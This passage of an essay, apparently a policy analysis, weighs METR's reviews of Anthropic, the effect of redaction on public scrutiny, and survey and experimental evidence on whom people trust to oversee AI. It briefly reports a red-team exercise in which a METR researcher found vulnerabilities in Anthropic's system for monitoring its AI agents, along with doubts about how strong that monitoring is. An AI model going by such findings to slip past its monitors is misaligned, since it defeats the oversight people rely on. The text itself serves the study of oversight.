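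| Review on automated research, 5 November | The same data and a private version of the risk report | Redact non-public information | Risk was low, but Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by July |

The October reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose. In November METR added that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Five days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models. Anthropic may have been planning to say so anyway, so the timing is only weak evidence that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

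These are substantial criticisms, and METR published them when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. An evaluator whose main aim was to please the company could have chosen milder words or waited a month. METR's more technical work is also a reason to trust it. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such results are good evidence of skill because the company can reproduce the attacks and check whether they work.

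In all three documents, though, METR either agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion or did not reject it. It accepted that the risk from the models under review was low, so nothing it wrote gave Anthropic a strong reason to delay a release. Severe criticism of a company's reasoning is easier for the company to accept than a finding that its newest model is dangerous. A company may even welcome some criticism, because a favourable verdict is more convincing from an evaluator known to be strict.

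### What redaction hides

METR gained rights and access between its October and November reports, but readers gained much less. The public could read all of the October review, though Anthropic could have blocked it entirely. METR knew far more by November, but the public could not see most of its best evidence. Wider access leads to more redaction, because a team that sees only a risk report learns little confidential information.

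Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a reasonable concern in an assessment of how AI speeds up research, since rivals could copy what worked. But outsiders would need the same details to judge whether METR's estimate was right. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more here than elsewhere, even though this is where METR is least sure of it.

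METR could at least tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than removing material silently, but readers still cannot tell whether another competent team would have drawn a different conclusion from the same material.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had explained why this matters in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that the study of loss-of-control risk is too immature for evaluators to just verify companies' claims, most of which are too vague to prove or disprove. Evaluators should behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust them not to lie, but could check their reasoning. Publishing evidence also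 makes it easier to tell which evaluators are competent, and harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard, and wrote that a careful reader's interpretation of it would be about as good as her own. Anthropic's redactions kept the November assessment from meeting the standard. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes wider doubts about the field's science and independence, and redaction makes both harder to settle.

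Anthropic could also let a government institute, or an evaluator with different funders and no friends at METR, read the full version and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A few more people would learn the secrets, but the public would no longer depend on one organisation's reading of them. Apollo's agreement usefully bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but somebody other than OpenAI would have to see the redacted passage to know whether it had complied.

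### Why a few critical reports settle so little

Suppose an evaluator is one of three types. A deferential evaluator almost never criticises the company. A fearless one reports what she finds regardless of the consequences for her. A fair-weather one is just as frank while her access is safe, but softens her findings when the company might revoke it. An outsider starts by thinking all three types equally likely. In ordinary conditions, the deferential evaluator has a 10% chance of publishing a severe review, and the other two each have a 70% chance.

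| Severe reviews in ordinary conditions | Deferential | Fair-weather | Fearless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| One | 6.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Three | 0.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

If three severe reviews are separate tests, they all but rule out a deferential evaluator. Even thirty more would not distinguish a fair-weather evaluator from a fearless one, because the two behave identically until someone threatens their access. METR's reviews are good evidence against Gyges's picture of staff who would mostly be spending time with their friends, but they cannot show what METR would do if, a week before launch, it believed a model was dangerous and Anthropic hinted that the arrangement might have to end.

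METR has some protection against such a threat. It does not depend on Anthropic for money, and it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Expelling an evaluator it had invited in so publicly would also hurt Anthropic. But the other companies might become warier of METR, since none of them wants an embedded evaluator to stop a launch. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once factories could not choose them, and METR's staff might also behave differently if their access did not depend on the company.

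A contract could weaken the threat of losing access. Anthropic could promise METR access for two or three years and several months' notice before ending it. METR could keep the right to finish its current assessment and publish a final report, including any dispute over why the arrangement ended. Its staff would then know that they could publish a harsh finding even if it lost them the next contract.

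## What surveys show about whom people trust

METR's reports on Anthropic have an effect only if insurers, customers, voters and lawmakers believe them and are willing to act on them. Surveys can measure some of this belief and willingness, but they bear on legitimacy only in the descriptive sense of whether people accept a body's authority. Pollsters have often asked who should oversee AI, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

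### Support for an independent regulator

The best-known British figure comes from a late 2025 poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. The poll surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,928 UK adults. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% thought it important that AI is regulated independently, and only 1% thought it "not at all" important. Summaries such as TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* describe this as 89% support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Other answers in the poll support that description. For example, 89% wanted government or regulators to be able to halt the use of AI tools that cause harm, and 82% wanted mandatory safety testing.

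But it is easy for a respondent to call independent regulation important. In two earlier surveys, the Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, asked who should be responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports that 41% chose an independent regulator in 2022, the most common answer. NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?* puts the figure at 58% in late 2024. Support seems to have grown, but 58% is still far below 89%. Many people may think independence matters and still want a ministry, or the companies, to be responsible for safe use.

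Support for a regulator is also different from trust in one. In the 2025 poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Yet ministers would probably appoint the regulator's chair and set its budget. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, and its AI Security Institute still relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, as the Ada Lovelace Institute complained in a report covered by MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Respondents were therefore approving of an idealised regulator with no record of mistakes, and some of that support would probably disappear once a minister had appointed its chair.

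Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found strong support for regulating AI in all of them. People who trusted their government were no more likely to support regulation than people who did not. A poll showing support for AI regulation is therefore not evidence that the public would trust a new agency to regulate it.

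### Experts, companies and governments

Polls that compare trust in different groups and institutions tend to rank experts first. The table compares an early US survey, described in Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019), with a more recent one in Fathom's *AI Governance*. The early survey measured confidence in each group or institution to manage AI, while Fathom asked whom people trusted to govern it.

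| Kind of body | Campus Technology | Fathom |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50% (university researchers) | 71% (independent experts) |
| Companies | 44% (Microsoft), 39% (Google) | 61% (tech companies) |
| Government | 49% (the military), 30% (civilian government) | 51% (federal agencies), 37% (elected officials) |
| International bodies | 41% (research organisations such as CERN), 29% (NATO) | – |

Fathom's figure for companies contrasts with the result of another US poll. In November 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted AI companies "to adequately prioritize safety". In its *National AI Toplines* (2025), 70% of respondents and 58% of Republicans said they distrusted them. Both organisations have a position to promote, since Fathom favours independent verification of AI and Demand Progress wants tighter control of technology companies. Both results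 could still be accurate, because a voter may think that AI companies know enough to help govern the technology but doubt that they would put safety before profit.

"Independent experts" also lead partly because of the label, which lets respondents assume that the experts are independent. People would need to check this for a real panel, since actual experts have former employers, funders and known opinions. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A panel of named scientists could therefore start with less trust from one party than the phrase "independent experts" suggests.

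*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 US adults, 78% of whom rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this answer as having no opinion, but some respondents may have distrusted every option, and the survey cannot separate the two groups.

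Of the people who chose a kind of body, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business, even though 72% also thought it important that the United States lead the world in AI. For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher, and their odds of choosing private firms were about 9% lower. However, the question was about who should run advanced AI, and people might answer differently about who should inspect it.

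Trust in a regulator also depends on who is asked. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in many countries whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. In Brazil, 58% of people mainly excited about AI did, compared with 30% of those mainly concerned. In Spain, the figure was 45% on the political right and 21% on the left. All were judging the same country, so the differences must come from their politics and their feelings about AI. An overseer could gain or lose much trust after an election without changing what it does.

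In the United States, the most popular design for an AI regulator, a bipartisan government agency, may now be the hardest to protect. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard and Harris survey wanted such an agency to regulate AI. Congress could require it to have members from both parties, but since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the members from the other party, as Trump did at the Federal Trade Commission.

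### Experiments on the design of an overseer

Researchers can reduce the problem of wording by randomly varying how they describe a body and comparing the answers. Lundgren and Tallberg did this with a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two proposals with randomly combined features. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

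A proposal's aim mattered most, with safety chosen over innovation by a margin of 12 percentage points. The gaps between governments and firms, and between international and national rules, were only about 3 points. All these gaps are smaller because the two proposals in a pair often shared a feature. When one proposal came from governments and the other from firms, people chose the government's about 53% of the time. Results also varied between countries.

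| Country | Government or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

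These results suggest that most people care more about what regulation is for than about who writes it. They are of little help in designing an AI overseer, because the experiment was about who makes the rules, not who checks that companies follow them.

Two other experiments address the design of AI oversight more directly. Rozas and Pérez-Durán, in *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, showed 1,200 people in Spain descriptions of a European AI regulator that varied in who sat on its management board and ethics committee and in whether its decisions were binding. Leidorf-Tidå and König, in *Designing for trust*, compared whole systems of AI regulation. Neither abstract gives an effect size. No experiment seems to have varied who pays an AI overseer, who can dismiss its members or how famous they are.

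In *The legitimacy of regulatory agencies*, Rimkutė and Mazepus gave 1,606 Dutch citizens different accounts of the European Food Safety Authority. Some explained the scientific basis of its decisions, and some described its reputation as good or bad. Explaining the science made the agency's rule-making seem more legitimate. A bad reputation made it seem less legitimate, but a good reputation did not help by itself, perhaps because people already assumed that a food safety agency was respectable. They might assume less about an unfamiliar AI evaluator. The experiment also tested the reputation of an agency, not a person. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a famous chair would improve an AI overseer's standing more than a clear explanation of its tests would.

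A regulator can also improve the image of the company it regulates. *Varieties of Regulatory Regimes and their Effect on Public Trust* tested nine regulatory designs on 1,195 people, measuring how much they would trust a hypothetical financial technology company. A state regulator raised trust in the company, and self-regulation lowered it. Trust rose further when the regulator relied on the company's pledges instead of strict oversight, as long as people considered the regulator trustworthy. If AI companies benefit in the same way, they have a commercial reason to welcome an overseer that looks strong, whether or not it finds many flaws.

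People who deal with regulators professionally may judge them differently. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?* reports an experiment with 752 decision-makers in six countries, whose trust depended on how well an agency performed, not on whether it was national or European. Insurers and officials would probably also like to judge AI overseers by performance, but they now have very little information about it.

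A cheap experiment could test whether trust in AI overseers rests on personal reputation or institutional design, without any company's permission. Researchers could describe a panel that reviews AI models, randomly varying whether its chair is a famous scientist or an unknown official and whether the company can dissolve it. After measuring trust, they could tell all respondents that the chair had resigned and measure it again. If legal protection makes trust more durable, trust should fall less among respondents told that the company cannot dissolve the panel.

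### A record that belongs to an institution

In *Central Bank Credibility*, Blinder (1999), a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, surveyed central bankers and academic economists about what makes a central bank believable. Both groups gave high ratings to a central bank's track record and low ratings to two theoretical devices, binding commitments made in advance and contracts that reward or penalise the banker. Walsh's contract, which ranked best in the model of the cautious central banker, is a contract of this kind.

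*Credibility and Transparency of Central Banks* reports that repeating the survey among private-sector economists produced very similar results. The economists thought the best ways to earn credibility were a history of honesty and a high level of independence, so they evidently did not see reputation and structure as alternatives.

Central bankers have a stake in these answers, since independence gives them power and a penalty contract could cost them money. Outside economists largely agreed with them, which is reassuring. But both surveys collected opinions about what builds credibility, and hardly any of the respondents can have seen a penalty contract in use. The statistics on central banks are better evidence of what independence achieves.

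Blinder's respondents valued the record of the bank itself, which a new governor can inherit. The economist Bordo says that credibility changes whenever inflation departs from the bank's aim, while reputation builds up over many years. Bordo adds that a reputation takes many good deeds to build and a single bad one can ruin it, which fits the Dutch finding that a bad reputation hurt more than a good one helped.

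A law cannot give a new institution a track record. The private-sector economists surveyed rated the Federal Reserve the most credible of seven large central banks. They did not regard the European Central Bank, then only a few years old, as highly credible, even though a treaty guarantees its independence. New AI overseers also lack a track record, so at first their credibility has to come from their members.

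Institutions can replace the credibility they borrow from well-known members only if outsiders can see what the institution itself decided. METR's critical reviews carry its name and will stay on its record after the people who wrote them leave. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee keeps its proceedings confidential, so if its well-known members left, even ten years of excellent decisions would give the public almost nothing to judge it by.

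### Whether trust is well placed

An overseer that wants to be trusted can improve its image instead of its tests. Ehrmann (2024) describes a survey of euro-area central bankers in which more than 70% called credibility and trust an "extremely important" aim of their communication. Respondents ranked it above the other listed aims, including accountability. The same aim is riskier for an AI evaluator because its leniency is harder to detect than a central bank's, so a lenient evaluator with skilled public relations could stay popular for years.

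*Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI, cites Busuioc and Maggetti, who agree with O'Neill that trust should match trustworthiness. Testing for that match requires measuring both how well an overseer works and how much people trust it. Suppose a regulator planted flaws in AI models, and one evaluator found 80% of them while another found 30%. If a poll showed that people trusted the two equally, their trust would not match the evaluators' competence.

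Insurers, government buyers and legislators' advisers would be more useful to survey than the general public, because they read evaluators' reports and make decisions that depend on them. Pollsters could ask them which evaluators they rely on, what evidence persuaded them, and what would make them stop. Few members of the public are likely to recognise METR or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so their answers would mostly reflect how the names sound. The "Safety and Security Committee", for example, would probably rate well because its name sounds reassuring.
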